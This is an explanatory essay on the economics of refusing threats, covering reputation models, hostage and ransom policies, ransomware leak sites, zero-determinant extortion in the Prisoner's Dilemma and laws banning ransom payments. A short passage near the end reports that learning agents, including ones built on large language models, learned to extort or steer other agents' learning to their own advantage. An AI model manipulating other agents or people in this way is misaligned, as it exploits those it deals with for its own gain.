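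The problem for a target who refuses all threats is how much harm she will suffer before people believe she will always refuse. Milgrom and Roberts prove a limit on how many times challengers will test someone who always fights, however many potential challengers there are.

Suppose threateners make a demand only if they think the chance of refusal is below 25 per cent. A true refuser always refuses, so each refusal more than quadruples their estimate of the chance that the target is one. Four refusals are enough to raise that estimate from one in a thousand to above 25 per cent, at which point the threats stop. Nine are enough if it starts at one in a million.

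Bob's threateners are bolder, because they make their $1,000 demands unless they think he is more than two-thirds likely to refuse. Each refusal multiplies t by at least 1.5. If t starts at 10 per cent, he might have to refuse five times before the demands stop, and if it starts at one in a thousand, seventeen times. Five ruined warehouses would cost him $50,000, so he could be sure of doing better than a payer only if a payer would face more than fifty demands. In twenty towns, a payer loses only $20,000.

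### A government's pledge never to negotiate

In Lapan and Sandler's 1988 model of hostage-taking, a government may regret its pledge never to negotiate if terrorists capture someone important enough. Lapan and Sandler also examine a version with several periods, in which a reputation can help the government keep its word. For example, if kidnappers demand $5 million and paying would encourage later kidnappings that cost the government another $20 million, it will refuse unless it considers losing the captive worse than losing $25 million. If one possible captive in fifty is that important to the government, kidnappers who seize people at random have a 2 per cent chance of payment.

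But kidnappers can choose their captives. When terrorists seized a group of schoolchildren at Maalot in May 1974, Sandler and Arce note, Israel was prepared to trade prisoners for them despite its policy of refusal. A government with a reputation to protect needs a stronger reason to break its pledge, but terrorists may still be able to create one by their choice of hostages.

Sandler and Arce describe a 1983 model in which terrorists use a government's past concessions to estimate what it is likely to concede next. Each exception to a pledge not to concede therefore makes hostages more valuable to the next group.

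A government may not want to refuse everyone even when its reputation matters. In a two-period game that Lapan and Sandler published in 1993, the government doesn't know how strong a terrorist group is and has to judge from the group's first attacks. It prefers giving in to groups whose first attacks exceed a certain level over resisting every group, because fighting a strong group would be very damaging. It will sometimes regret giving in to a weak group that used most of its resources at the start. Because the result concerns groups that can keep attacking, it is a stronger argument against refusing demands during a long campaign than against refusing a single ransom.

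### Tests of resolve

Someone who expects Bob to refuse may threaten him anyway to find out whether he means it. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that he will pay. A single demand for $1,000 would lose her $350 on average, because she would collect $1,000 one time in ten and lose $500 the other nine. But if she could make ten more demands, and Bob would pay them all if he paid the first, the first threat would gain her $650 on average, because she would have a one-in-ten chance of collecting $11,000 and would still lose only $500 if he refused.

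Threateners who want to know whether Bob will give in have a reason to let somebody else test him first. In Milgrom and Roberts's model, early tests of a chain store come from the competitors with the least to lose by entering its markets. These tests are more likely if competitors think the chain might have a rule of never fighting. Once it has fought, they know it has no such rule, and most of them stay away while many markets remain.

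A refuser should expect tests soon after she announces her policy, often from people with little to lose. These people are the hardest to deter, and some may want to do the harm for its own sake. An early threat doesn't show that the policy has failed.

In both models, one concession destroys the target's reputation, and threateners ignore any later refusals. Kreps and Wilson admit that they made reputation unusually easy to destroy, and say this seems to be part of why it is so powerful.

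A concession may reveal less in practice than in the models. A government that gives in to save a hundred children may still refuse to pay for one soldier's release, and kidnappers who understand this will learn little about whether it would pay an ordinary ransom. Extortionists would learn much more about Bob if he paid a small sum for a warehouse, because he would have no such excuse. A target who claims to refuse all threats can't use that excuse either, because even an understandable payment shows that her claim was false.

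Testers might try to save money by starting with a small threat. Alice could threaten to break a window unless Bob pays her $10. If he pays, she knows that he isn't a true refuser. If he refuses, she learns much less, because many people would accept a broken window on principle but pay to save a warehouse. Someone who refuses small threats may therefore still face a large one.

### Secret payments

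An ordinary Bob would like to pay in secret. In the kidnapping example, $20 million of the cost of paying came from later kidnappers who would hear about the payment. If the government could hide it from them, it would pay for any captive whose loss it considered worse than losing $5 million. The kidnappers who received the money would still know, and they could come back or tell others.

A target may keep some of its reputation even after many people learn that it paid. Kreps and Wilson credit the economist Paul Milgrom with the observation that the chain store may keep fighting when every competitor knows it is weak, as long as each doesn't know whether the others know. Bob might refuse Alice, even though she has heard about his secret payment, to impress someone he thinks hasn't.

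The possibility of secret payments also damages the reputation of people who really do refuse. Suppose that 10 per cent of those who say they never pay are telling the truth, that the rest always pay secretly, and that threateners back down half the time when they meet a refusal. If a hundred of these people are threatened, ninety pay and escape harm, five refuse and escape harm, and five refuse and are harmed. Of the 95 who are unharmed, only five, or one in nineteen, are telling the truth. An outsider who sees that Bob was threatened and is unharmed should therefore be more doubtful than before that he really refuses to pay.

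The clearest public evidence that someone refused a threat is often the harm that followed. A burnt warehouse is strong evidence that Bob refused to pay. If threateners never backed down, an undamaged one would prove that he had paid. Similarly, when a hostage comes home, the government may have paid nothing, but it will struggle to convince the next kidnappers of that.

### Why threateners harm known refusers

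Once Bob has refused, pressing the button costs Alice $500 and gets her nothing from him. Uncertainty about his policy would explain why she makes the threat, but not why she carries it out after he refuses. She may do so to protect her own reputation.

Kreps and Wilson also study a long contest between one chain and one competitor. The competitor doesn't know whether the chain will always fight, and the chain doesn't know whether the competitor gains from entering even if the chain fights. Each has a reason to keep going in the hope that the other will give up first, so they may fight for some time even though each is almost certain to lose money in the short run. Kreps and Wilson compare this to Chicken and to a price war.

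In a version where the two sides can give in at any moment, Kreps and Wilson work out which of them has the advantage. Translated to Alice and Bob, the contest is evenly balanced when the chance that Alice will never stop equals

t^((H − d)/k)

The exponent is Bob's loss from fighting divided by Alice's. Bob loses $9,000 more by refusing than by paying, and Alice loses $500 by pressing the button, so the exponent is 18. If there is a 1 per cent chance that Alice will never stop, people must be about 77 per cent sure that Bob is a true refuser for the two reputations to balance. With a weaker reputation, an ordinary Bob may give in at the start. If Bob and Alice lost the same amount by fighting, equal reputations would balance.

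Kreps and Wilson stress that such a contest develops only if both sides have a lasting stake. Someone who will make only one threat has no reputation to build, so she has little reason to persist against a refuser. A gang or armed group that makes threats for a living has much more reason to persist, and all its other targets are watching.

Weak groups may need an audience the most. The political scientists Kydd and Walter argue that people find it hard to believe threats from weak actors, so terrorists have to show publicly how far they will go. In their example, a threat to kill 3,000 Americans unless the United States withdrew from Saudi Arabia would have caused some concern, but far less than the September 11 attacks did. A target who refuses gives such a group a chance to show that its threats are real.

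### The hostages of 2014

Islamic State, the armed group that controlled large parts of Syria and Iraq in 2014, held American, British and other European hostages together. That spring it released several of the Europeans, including French and Spanish journalists, reportedly for ransom, although the French government denied paying. The American and British governments had well-known policies of not paying ransoms. Between August and November the group killed three American and two British hostages and published videos of their deaths.

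The group may have wanted to convince other governments and families that it would kill captives whose ransoms went unpaid. But it had already released most of the hostages it ransomed before it published the first of these videos, which limits how much this motive can explain. The killings could still have influenced later negotiations.

American air strikes on the group in Iraq began less than two weeks before the first video, which presented the killing as a response to them. Killing an American on camera could also serve as revenge, a warning to Washington and publicity, whatever the group thought about ransoms. These benefits would make k negative, and a reputation for refusing does not deter someone who gains from being refused.

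Doubt about the American policy may also have played a part. In May 2014 the United States had exchanged five Taliban detainees for a captured soldier, Bowe Bergdahl. American officials distinguished a prisoner exchange from a ransom, but kidnappers may not have cared about the difference. And if the group's fighters seized whatever foreigners they could find, the policy could not have protected Americans until after they were captured.

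The deaths show that a known policy of refusing doesn't protect everyone it covers, but not how many other Americans and Britons the group would have taken if their governments had paid. RAND, an American research organisation, notes that the killings reopened the question of whether the no-concessions policy works. Researchers still dispute the statistics, partly because governments hide payments and nobody can count the kidnappings that a policy prevented.

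### Publishing refusers' data

Ransomware groups have found an easier way to make examples of refusers. Many now copy a company's files before encrypting them and, if the company doesn't pay, publish the files on a website that lists their victims. A group called Maze drew attention to this tactic in late 2019, when it released files from the security company Allied Universal.

Good backups let a company recover encrypted files, but they don't stop the group from publishing stolen ones. Publishing costs the group almost nothing, since it already has the files, so k is close to zero. The group can benefit because publishing may make its other victims more likely to pay. Suppose a group has attacked 1,000 companies and demands $100,000 from each. If publishing one refuser's files makes each of the other 999 0.01 percentage points more likely to pay, the group gains nearly $10,000 on average.

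At that price, even a company that is certain to refuse could be worth attacking. If breaking in cost $5,000, the group would profit from the example alone. A reputation for refusing would lower the expected payment from this company to zero without making it safe. The company would be safer if the group had already published many refusers' files, because one more example would then persuade few people. A new group, or one whose threats people have begun to doubt, has more to gain by making an example of the company.

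Paying a ransomware group doesn't reliably protect a company's stolen data, since the company can't check that the group has deleted every copy. When British police and their partners took over the servers of the ransomware group LockBit in 2024, they found data from victims who had paid. A group that wants future victims to pay has reason to hide that it kept earlier victims' data.

An extortion group's list of refusers can work against the group in one respect, because it gives each company whose files are published public evidence that it didn't meet the demand. A company that escaped harm would find that hard to prove. Later extortionists who only want money may therefore look elsewhere.

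## Threateners who learn from experience instead of predicting

Some threateners keep doing whatever has brought in money and drop whatever hasn't, without trying to predict what a target will do. A refuse-all policy can't deter them in advance, because they learn about it only by making threats and being refused.

Suppose again that Bob owns many warehouses, and each week Alice can threaten to destroy $10,000 of his goods unless he pays her $1,000. If he refuses, she always carries out the threat, which costs her $500. She tries it once, then continues as long as her net gain from him is above zero. If Bob refuses from the start, she gives up after ruining one warehouse. If he pays ten times before he starts refusing, she gives up only after twenty refusals have cancelled her gains, and those refusals cost him $200,000.

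Computer scientists study a more careful learner, called a no-regret learner. Over a long game, she does almost as well per round as if she had always played the single action that looks best in hindsight. Deng, Schneider and Sivan proved in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) that someone playing against a no-regret learner can do almost as well as if he could publicly commit to a strategy, just by playing that strategy every round. Each bad response to it lowers the learner's payoff, so she can respond badly in only a shrinking share of rounds.

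Bob's strategy is to refuse. For many learning algorithms, total regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds. If Alice's regret after *n* weeks is at most $500 × √*n*, she can make at most √*n* threats. Over 100 weeks, that is up to ten threats, which would cost Bob $100,000, as much as paying every week. Refusing is certain to be cheaper only over more than 100 weeks. If the harm were 1,000 times the demand instead of ten times, that would rise to more than a million weeks.

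The proof requires that threatening a refuser leaves Alice worse off. If she is bluffing and loses nothing by making a threat, she has no reason to stop. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) notes that the usual benchmark assumes the learner breaks such ties in the committed player's favour, which a real learning algorithm may not do. The guarantee can also fail against several learners at once, as a two-learner example in *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) shows. Bob can still teach each threatener separately if what she gains depends only on how he responds to her.

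Deng and colleagues' result works just as well for a threatener. If Alice threatens Bob every week and always follows through when he refuses, and Bob is the one who learns from experience, he will learn to pay.

### Extortion in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect, and can react to each other's earlier choices. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can use these reactions to claim an unfair share of the gains from cooperation.

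With the usual scores, both players get 1 point a round if they both defect. Call whatever a player averages above 1 that player's surplus. Alice can choose a number χ (the Greek letter chi), called the extortion factor, and make sure that

Alice's average − 1 = χ × (Bob's average − 1)

She needs to remember only the previous round. The table gives one of her strategies for χ = 3.

| Previous round | Alice's score | Bob's score | Chance that Alice cooperates next | Alice's surplus minus 3 times Bob's |
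|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | 11/13 | −4 |
| Only Alice cooperated | 0 | 5 | 1/2 | −13 |
| Only Bob cooperated | 5 | 0 | 7/26 | +7 |
| Both defected | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Press and Dyson prove the general result with determinants, but arithmetic is enough for this case. Over a long game, Alice must switch from cooperating to defecting as often as she switches back. She switches to defecting with probability 4/26 after a round like the first row and 13/26 after one like the second, and she switches back with probability 7/26 after one like the third. So 4 times the share of rounds in the first row, plus 13 times the share in the second, must equal 7 times the share in the third. The last column contains the same numbers, so it averages zero whatever Bob does, and Alice's surplus is three times his.

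Bob can therefore raise his own score only by raising Alice's three times as much. His best response is to cooperate in every round. Alice then cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11, so he averages 1.91 points and she averages 3.73. If he always defects, she soon stops cooperating for good and they both average 1.

Bob doesn't have to understand any of this to end up cooperating. Press and Dyson simulated a player who kept making small changes that raised his own score, against an opponent with an extortion factor (χ) of 5. In every run, he ended up giving the extortioner her highest possible score, though they did not prove that this must always happen. Alice can't profit from raising χ indefinitely, however, because the most Bob can earn falls towards 1 and he loses his reason to cooperate.

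This kind of extortion involves no spoken threat, and Bob may never notice a demand. Like a threat, it leaves him worse off if he doesn't comply, and Alice also loses if he resists. But by resisting, Bob only misses out on a gain, whereas if he refuses to pay to protect his warehouse, he loses something he already had. Alice's strategy resembles an offer when compared with mutual defection, and a threat only when compared with the 3 points each could get by cooperating fairly.

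Press and Dyson advise an extortioner facing a simple learner to commit to a strategy and leave it unchanged. If Bob realises that she might change it, he can defect in the hope that she will lower χ. They compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. But defecting won't get Bob a lower χ if she really has stopped revising her strategy.

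### People against extortionate programs

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, tested whether people give in to such strategies. Sixty students each played 60 rounds against one of four computer programs, without knowing that their opponent was a program. Two of the programs were extortionate and two were generous. The generous ones also tied the players' scores together, but let the human do at least as well as the program. In theory, students would earn the most by cooperating in every round, whichever program they faced.

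The students cooperated in 67.7 per cent of rounds against the generous programs and 34.2 per cent against the extortionate ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortionate programs never cooperated, compared with one in thirty of those facing generous ones. The extortionate programs earned more than their human opponents, but they averaged 19 and 21 cents a round, while both generous programs averaged about 24.

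Resistance cost the students money. Against the more extortionate program, reducing cooperation by 10 per cent cost a student 1.1 cents a round and the program 2.9 cents. Students facing this program earned an average of €7.65 from the game, but would have earned about €11.50 by cooperating fully. The program's strategy was fixed, so their resistance could not make it fairer.

Some of these students may not have had time to discover that cooperating would earn them more points. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, therefore varied both the length of the game and whether students knew they were playing a computer. Among students who knew and played 500 rounds, cooperation with the extortionate program rose from 56 per cent in the first hundred rounds to 76 per cent in the last hundred, and the program averaged 2.94 points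 a round, compared with 2.26 for the generous one. Extortion did no better than generosity in 60-round games, and it did worse whenever students didn't know they were playing a computer, even over 500 rounds.

So lack of time can't be the whole explanation. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, which reanalyses the 2014 data, also doubts that selfish learning fully explains how people adapt. Wang and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine. The students may also have seen little point in punishing something they didn't expect to change. Either way, a threatener who can pass for a machine may meet less resistance.

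### Making extortion unprofitable

In *Outlearning extortioners*, Chen and Fu (2023) studied the case where Bob's strategy is fixed and Alice, the extortioner, adapts. They looked for strategies that make her score fall whenever she raises χ, and called these strategies unbending. Against an unbending strategy, Alice maximises her score by reducing χ to 1, which gives both players the same score.

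In one example, Bob uses a generous strategy that ties the scores together differently. For every point Alice's average falls below 3, his falls 2 points below 3. Both players' rules must hold at once, so together they determine the scores.

| χ | Bob always cooperates: Alice, Bob | Bob is unbending: Alice, Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00, 3.00 | 3.00, 3.00 |
| 2 | 3.50, 2.25 | 2.33, 1.67 |
| 3 | 3.73, 1.91 | 2.20, 1.40 |
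| 5 | 3.94, 1.59 | 2.11, 1.22 |

Alice still outscores Bob whenever χ is above 1, but she would score more by being fair. If she starts with χ = 3, Bob teaches her this by being unbending, and scores about half a point a round less than he would by giving in. Once she has become fair, he gains about 1.1 points a round. If she takes 100 rounds to change, he needs about 47 fair rounds to recover what he lost.

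If Bob always defected, Alice would average 1 point whatever χ she chose, so she would have no reason to lower it and treat him more fairly. To teach her to be fair, Bob has to cooperate some of the time, so that fair treatment earns her more points than extortion. Refusing threats to his warehouses is simpler because Alice only has to learn to leave him alone.

An unbending strategy doesn't always lead to cooperation if the other player can use strategies besides extortion. Chen and Fu found that against some unbending strategies, a learner may end up either cooperating or always defecting, depending on where she starts. Other unbending strategies lead her to cooperate from any starting point.

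Extortion also becomes less profitable as it spreads. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) points out that two extortioners hold each other to a surplus of zero. *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) models players who interact with their neighbours on a grid. In this model, extortioners with a large enough extortion factor χ can make up half of a population in which everyone else always cooperates. Once the population includes unbending players, extortioners can't dominate however large χ is.

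### Who adapts, and who can hold out longer

Press and Dyson's extortioner and Chen and Fu's unbending target both succeed because their opponents adapt to them. Chen and Fu also model cases where both players adapt at different speeds, and find that even an unbending player who learns quickly can bring about fairness, as long as he remains unbending to some degree. Hilbe and colleagues note that an extortioner has to be stubborn or adapt more slowly than her opponent. Both sides therefore have a reason to learn slowly, much as both sides in a commitment race have a reason not to find out what the other has done.

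An extortioner may also have reasons to hold out that aren't reflected in the scores. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, Lutz Becks and Manfred Milinski offered some human players a €10 bonus for beating their opponents. The opponents gave up money to punish extortion, and without the bonus, extortioners would have earned less than generous players. But the bonus more than made up for the difference, and the extortioners did not become more cooperative. A gang member who wins respect by never backing down may likewise keep making threats after victims refuse.

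Power also helps extortioners. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, one member of each group could have a partner replaced. Those who used this power to extort averaged 27.1 cents a round and their partners 16.1 cents, while those who didn't extort averaged 22.1 cents. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found that people try to extort one another but succeed only in games where extortion can be part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, their attempts made cooperation break down.

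Artificial agents can learn to extort without being given Press and Dyson's formula. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), agents that accounted for how their opponents learn arrived at similar strategies when trained against simple learners. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that agents built on large language models could steer other agents' learning to their own advantage in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and other games. The same methods could guide both sides towards cooperation when their interests were closer.

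Alice may be able to exploit a target who learns from experience in ways other than simply being stubborn. Deng and colleagues show that if Bob can only pay or refuse, Alice gains no more from his learning than she could from an open commitment. But if he has three or more possible responses and favours whichever has worked best so far, in some games she can gain more by changing her behaviour over time. He can prevent this by also checking, for each response he has used, whether a different one would have done better on those occasions.

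Resisting extortion is often harder than the stakes in these experiments make it look. Against an extortion factor of 3, a player who stops cooperating altogether loses 0.91 points a round, while the extortioner loses 2.73. But when Bob refuses to pay for a warehouse, he ends up $9,000 worse off than if he had paid, and Alice only $1,500 worse off. If she learns slowly, he may run out of warehouses before she gives up. If the first threat is against everything he owns, he has no chance to teach her, so refusing protects him only if she has already learned from refusals by people like him.

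## Making refusal credible through laws, frozen assets and delegation

A law that bars everyone in Bob's position from paying could lead threateners to leave him alone even before he has refused anyone. It could also help a target who wants to be known as a refuser but expects to give in. Ellsberg's list of techniques included binding oneself and putting up a forfeit, and a government can impose either on people who haven't chosen it. But the government then has to enforce the law against victims who may be desperate to pay.

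### When a penalty is enough

Suppose a government punishes anyone who pays. Let F be the penalty, in the same units as the demand, and let q be the probability that the authorities find out and impose it. A target who refuses loses x·H on average, and one who pays loses the demand plus q·F. So she still pays if

x·H > d + q·F

Suppose a gang encrypts a firm's files and demands $1 million to unlock them. Replacing the files would cost the firm $3 million. The gang will unlock them only if it is paid, so x is 1. Without a ban, the firm pays. If a ban sets a $5 million fine for paying and the firm thinks it has an even chance of getting caught, paying would cost $3.5 million on average. That is more than replacing the files, so the firm refuses.

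Suppose a family also faces a demand for $1 million, from kidnappers holding their daughter. Her parents consider her death as bad as losing $50 million, and they think the kidnappers are 50 per cent likely to kill her if the family refuses to pay.

| | Firm | Family |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss from refusing | $3 million | $25 million |
| Average loss from paying, no ban | $1 million | $1 million |
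| Average loss from paying, with the ban | $3.5 million | $3.5 million |
| Choice under the ban | Refuse | Pay |
| Average penalty needed to stop a $1 million payment | $2 million | $24 million |

If the parents had a 50% chance of being caught, only a fine of more than $48 million would deter them, and no court could collect that from people who don't have it. Prison is unlikely to work either, since many parents would serve a few years to save a child.

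The chance of punishment probably differs too. A firm's payment leaves traces that auditors and former employees can find. A family can pay in cash and tell nobody, and prosecutors may not want to prosecute a relative for paying. If q were one in a hundred for the family, the fine would add only $50,000 to the average cost of paying.

The parents might doubt that paying would save her. The Irish Times' *The ransom option* reported in 1997 that 93 people had died while held by kidnappers in Italy since 1969, including 47 for whom someone had paid a ransom. If y is the probability that the harm happens even after payment, the left side of the condition becomes (x − y)·H. With y at 30 per cent, paying is still worth $10 million to the family, far more than it costs.

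A threatener can also respond to a penalty by demanding less. The firm in the example would pay up to $500,000. If the gang cuts its demand to $490,000, the firm pays and loses an average of $2.99 million, including the fine, compared with $1 million without the ban. To rule out every payment, the average penalty must be at least x·H, or close enough that the most the gang could collect wouldn't cover its costs. A weaker penalty leaves each victim who still pays worse off, and is worthwhile only if it deters enough threateners.

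### Italy's frozen assets

Italy tried to prevent families from paying ransoms by seizing their assets. Under the government's *Decreto Legge 15 gennaio 1991 n. 8*, a prosecutor investigating a kidnapping for ransom must ask a judge to seize the assets of the victim, the victim's spouse, and any relatives or in-laws who live with them, and the judge must order the seizure. Parliament made the decree permanent, with amendments, that March. According to The Irish Times, the legislation also made it a crime to try to negotiate with kidnappers.

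The advantage of a freeze over a fine is that, if it works, the family can't pay even if they want to, so it doesn't matter whether the kidnappers believe the family is determined to refuse. But the freeze has to cover all the money the family can find, including cash in a foreign bank and loans from friends or criminals. If the family can still raise $200,000, kidnappers who know this can demand that amount, or keep the victim longer while the family looks for more.

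Some magistrates froze assets before the law required it. *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta* (Barbieri and Mete, 2021) describes one such case. Members of the 'Ndrangheta, the Calabrian mafia, kidnapped Cesare Casella in Pavia in January 1988. They first asked for eight billion lire, then for one billion, which his family paid that August. The kidnappers called this a first instalment and asked for more. The magistrate, Vincenzo Calia, froze the relatives' bank accounts and planned an ambush. A special police unit considered an armed operation unsuitable and suggested paying the second instalment, so Calia turned to a unit of the Carabinieri, Italy's military police.

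On Christmas Eve 1989 the Carabinieri surprised three kidnappers at a supposed handover and captured one of them. Other police officers, unaware of the plan, heard the shooting and came to the scene. The hostage, Casella, freed himself a month later, after 743 days in captivity. One official had been freezing accounts while others recommended payment, so the kidnappers had good reason to keep demanding money.

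The 1991 law was meant to end this confusion. It made the freeze automatic and let the Interior Ministry set up a joint unit under the magistrate in charge of each case. But Barbieri and Mete think ransoms very probably continued. They find more evidence of payments in the 1990s than before, perhaps because officials found it harder to hide secret state funds from journalists. Criminal investigations had uncovered a fairly stable network of state agents, intermediaries and gang members who settled kidnappings for money. Barbieri and Mete can't establish which victims the state paid for, since nobody is likely to release such records. They suggest the ministry closed its secret channels only when the gangs were already giving up kidnapping.

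Families also found ways around the freeze. According to a bill in the Italian Parliament, it had often led relatives to refuse all cooperation with investigators. Some negotiated secretly through third parties, who were sometimes in league with the kidnappers, and some tried to get the ransom money from criminals. A bill in the Italian Senate quoted the writer Salvatore Mannuzzu, who thought that a father would use every trick he could and pay in the end, and that the ban only made captivity longer and more dangerous.

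Enforcement could be intrusive. After kidnappers took Silvia Melis in Sardinia in 1997, police parked a caravan outside her father's house, filmed his movements and monitored his calls. He complained that they were watching him more closely than the kidnappers. When she escaped that November, he said the family had paid nothing. The publisher Nicola Grauso later claimed to have delivered a ransom.

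Defenders of the law cited official figures showing 631 kidnappings from 1969 to 1991 and 38 in the following six years. One contribution to the Italian Senate debate concluded from these figures that the law had deterred kidnappers. But most of the fall came before the law. Barbieri and Mete count an average of 46 kidnappings a year from 1974 to 1984 and ten a year over the next decade, and they consider the law a weak explanation for the decline.

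Figures from Vannini, Detotto and Mccannon (2019), in *Ransom Kidnapping*, give only mixed support to the complaint about longer captivity. The average kidnapping lasted 49 days in the 1970s, 99 in the 1980s and 74 in the 1990s, although captivity did get longer around the time the law was being prepared and introduced. They conclude from their own analysis that limiting a family's ability to pay makes kidnapping less frequent but may lead to more deaths and longer captivity.

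### Colombia and the defence of necessity

Colombia went further than Italy. The Congreso de Colombia's *Ley 40 de 1993* (1993), dated 19 January, combined criminal penalties, asset controls, duties for banks and a ban on ransom insurance. Ten months later, the Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia No. C-542/93* (1993) removed most of the provisions that would have stopped a family from paying.

| Article | Provision | After the ruling |
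|---|---|---|
| 12 | One to two years in prison for arranging ransom insurance or helping to negotiate a ransom | Valid unless a defence such as necessity applies |
| 16 | Dismissal and a ten-year ban from office for officials who help to pay | Valid unless such a defence applies |
| 18 | Control over the assets of the victim's family | Struck down |
| 19 | No legal claims for people who hand over ransom money | Struck down |
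| 20, 21, 24 | Duties and fines to stop banks from releasing or lending ransom money | Struck down |
| 25 | Possible loss of state contracts for companies whose managers help pay an employee's ransom | Valid unless such a defence applies |
| 26 | Ransom insurance void, with fines for insurers | Valid, apart from a reference to Article 12 |

Article 18 covered more people than the Italian freeze. It applied to relatives as distant as uncles and nephews, whether or not they lived with the victim, and prosecutors could extend it to friends and companies. Those covered could keep using their property but needed permission to sell or mortgage it outside their normal business.

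Even before the ruling, the law allowed exceptions. Families who reported a kidnapping and cooperated could agree on a procedure without asset controls. Banks had to tell prosecutors about unusual withdrawals but could release the money if they had no answer after ten days, so kidnappers who knew this could wait.

The case depended on a defence in the criminal code that justifies an act needed to protect one's own or another person's right from a present or imminent danger. The person must have no other way to avoid the danger, must not have caused it deliberately or carelessly, and must have no legal duty to face it. The Court found that people who pay to save a hostage usually meet these conditions, and that Congress couldn't take the defence away from them. It added that a ban on paying would be unconstitutional even without a criminal penalty.

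The ruling in effect set F to zero for the people with the highest x·H. Only people who took part for profit or to enrich the kidnappers still risked prison. Punishing them does little to deter kidnapping, since kidnappers get their money mainly from people who are frightened for a hostage.

Colombia's acting inspector general, who wanted the Court to strike the provisions down, argued that the recent fall in kidnappings was only apparent. He thought more families were keeping quiet because they feared for their relatives and feared prosecution. The ruling gives no figures to support this, and unreported cases are hard to count, but families who want to pay have a clear incentive to stay silent, because q is close to zero if nobody reports the kidnapping. The law did punish failure to report with six months to a year in prison, but a family willing to risk a longer sentence for paying is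 unlikely to report for fear of a shorter one.

A ban that makes families hide kidnappings from the police also prevents some rescues. The president's human rights adviser, who defended the law, told the Court that prompt reports were leading to more and more rescues.

### Bans on ransomware payments by public bodies

The example of the firm suggests that payment bans should work better for organisations than for families. Two American states have imposed them on public bodies. Since November 2021, North Carolina has barred state agencies and local governments from paying, or even communicating with, attackers who encrypt their data and offer to unlock it for a ransom. Since July 2022, Florida has barred state agencies, counties and municipalities from paying or otherwise complying with a ransomware demand.

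The laws cover slightly different threats. Florida's definition includes demands for money to keep stolen data private, while North Carolina's refers to encrypted data and so may not cover a gang that only steals files.

Both provisions work mainly by denying officials the authority to spend public money on ransoms, and neither sets a fine for paying. An official also can't easily hide a ransom payment from auditors. These constraints make the refusal fairly credible, but they haven't kept all attackers away. In July 2024, after its deadline for payment had passed, a gang called RansomHub published data that it said came from Florida's health department.

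The United Kingdom has announced a similar ban but had not put it into law by early December 2026. The government opened a consultation in January 2025, and Mondaq's *The UK's Ransomware Strategy* reports that 72 per cent of respondents supported a ban for public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. That July the government said it would go ahead. A June 2026 opinion piece, Computer Weekly's *Ransomware bans won’t stop ransomware. Resilience might*, suggested that the plan's absence from the King's Speech, in which the government sets out its planned laws, was a sign that it had lost momentum.

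The government revived the plan on 3 December. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* announced that the ban would cover hospitals, schools, councils and infrastructure such as power stations, and would be part of the National Security Bill. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms* pointed out that the announcement gave no timetable and didn't explain how the government would enforce the ban. Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026) cites a BBC report that the ban will also apply to threats to publish stolen data, and that organisations could be fined for paying.

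Private firms outside Britain's planned ban on ransom payments could still pay. According to CNA's *Britain to ban ransom payments, tighten cyberattack reporting rules*, medium and large firms among them would have to report attacks within 72 hours and tell the authorities if they paid. This should make secret payments riskier, but a firm that wants to hide a payment also has a reason to hide the attack.

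A ban on ransom payments deters only attackers who consider it before they attack. Some participants at a 2025 workshop held by RUSI, a British defence think tank, doubted that it would reduce attacks much, because most gangs take whatever opportunities they find and don't single out British targets. Suppose a gang breaks into 1,000 organisations around the world, of which ten fall under the ban, and three in ten victims normally pay. The ban costs the gang three payments out of 300. If the gang can't tell which organisations are covered until it is inside their networks, it has little reason to change its methods. The ten organisations under the ban, meanwhile, can't pay to get their data back.

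Gangs that do choose their targets may turn to private firms, as a security executive quoted in Infosecurity Magazine expects. Some of those firms supply the bodies the ban stops from paying. In 2024 attackers disrupted London hospitals by attacking a private laboratory that processed their blood tests. If a supplier is allowed to pay and a hospital isn't, a gang can still profit from endangering patients. A hospital could let its supplier pay and cover the cost in the next contract, much as Italian families used intermediaries. Respondents to the British consultation disagreed about whether to extend the ban to supply chains.

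Secrecy could also weaken the ban. Novostimira's *Лікарням, школам і електростанціям у Британії заборонять платити викуп хакерам* (2026), an article in Ukrainian, cites a BBC report that the government, for security reasons, would not publish a full list of the infrastructure operators covered but would tell each one privately. Attackers will guess that a power station is on the list, but they may not know that a less obvious operator is, so that operator might lose the option of paying without gaining any protection.

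### Insurance and sanctions

Insurance can make a target more willing to pay or less, depending on what it covers. If an insurer pays a share s of any ransom, the target pays when

x·H > (1 − s)·d + q·F

Insurance can leave a victim paying only a small part of a ransom. In 2019, before Florida banned such payments by cities, Lake City agreed to a ransom of about $460,000, of which its own share was a $10,000 deductible. Paying made sense for the city if refusing would cost it more than $10,000. Insurance against the damage has the opposite effect, because it lowers H, the victim's loss from refusing. An insurer that covers both the ransom and the damage will often prefer whichever is cheaper, so extortionists can set their demands below the cost of the damage.

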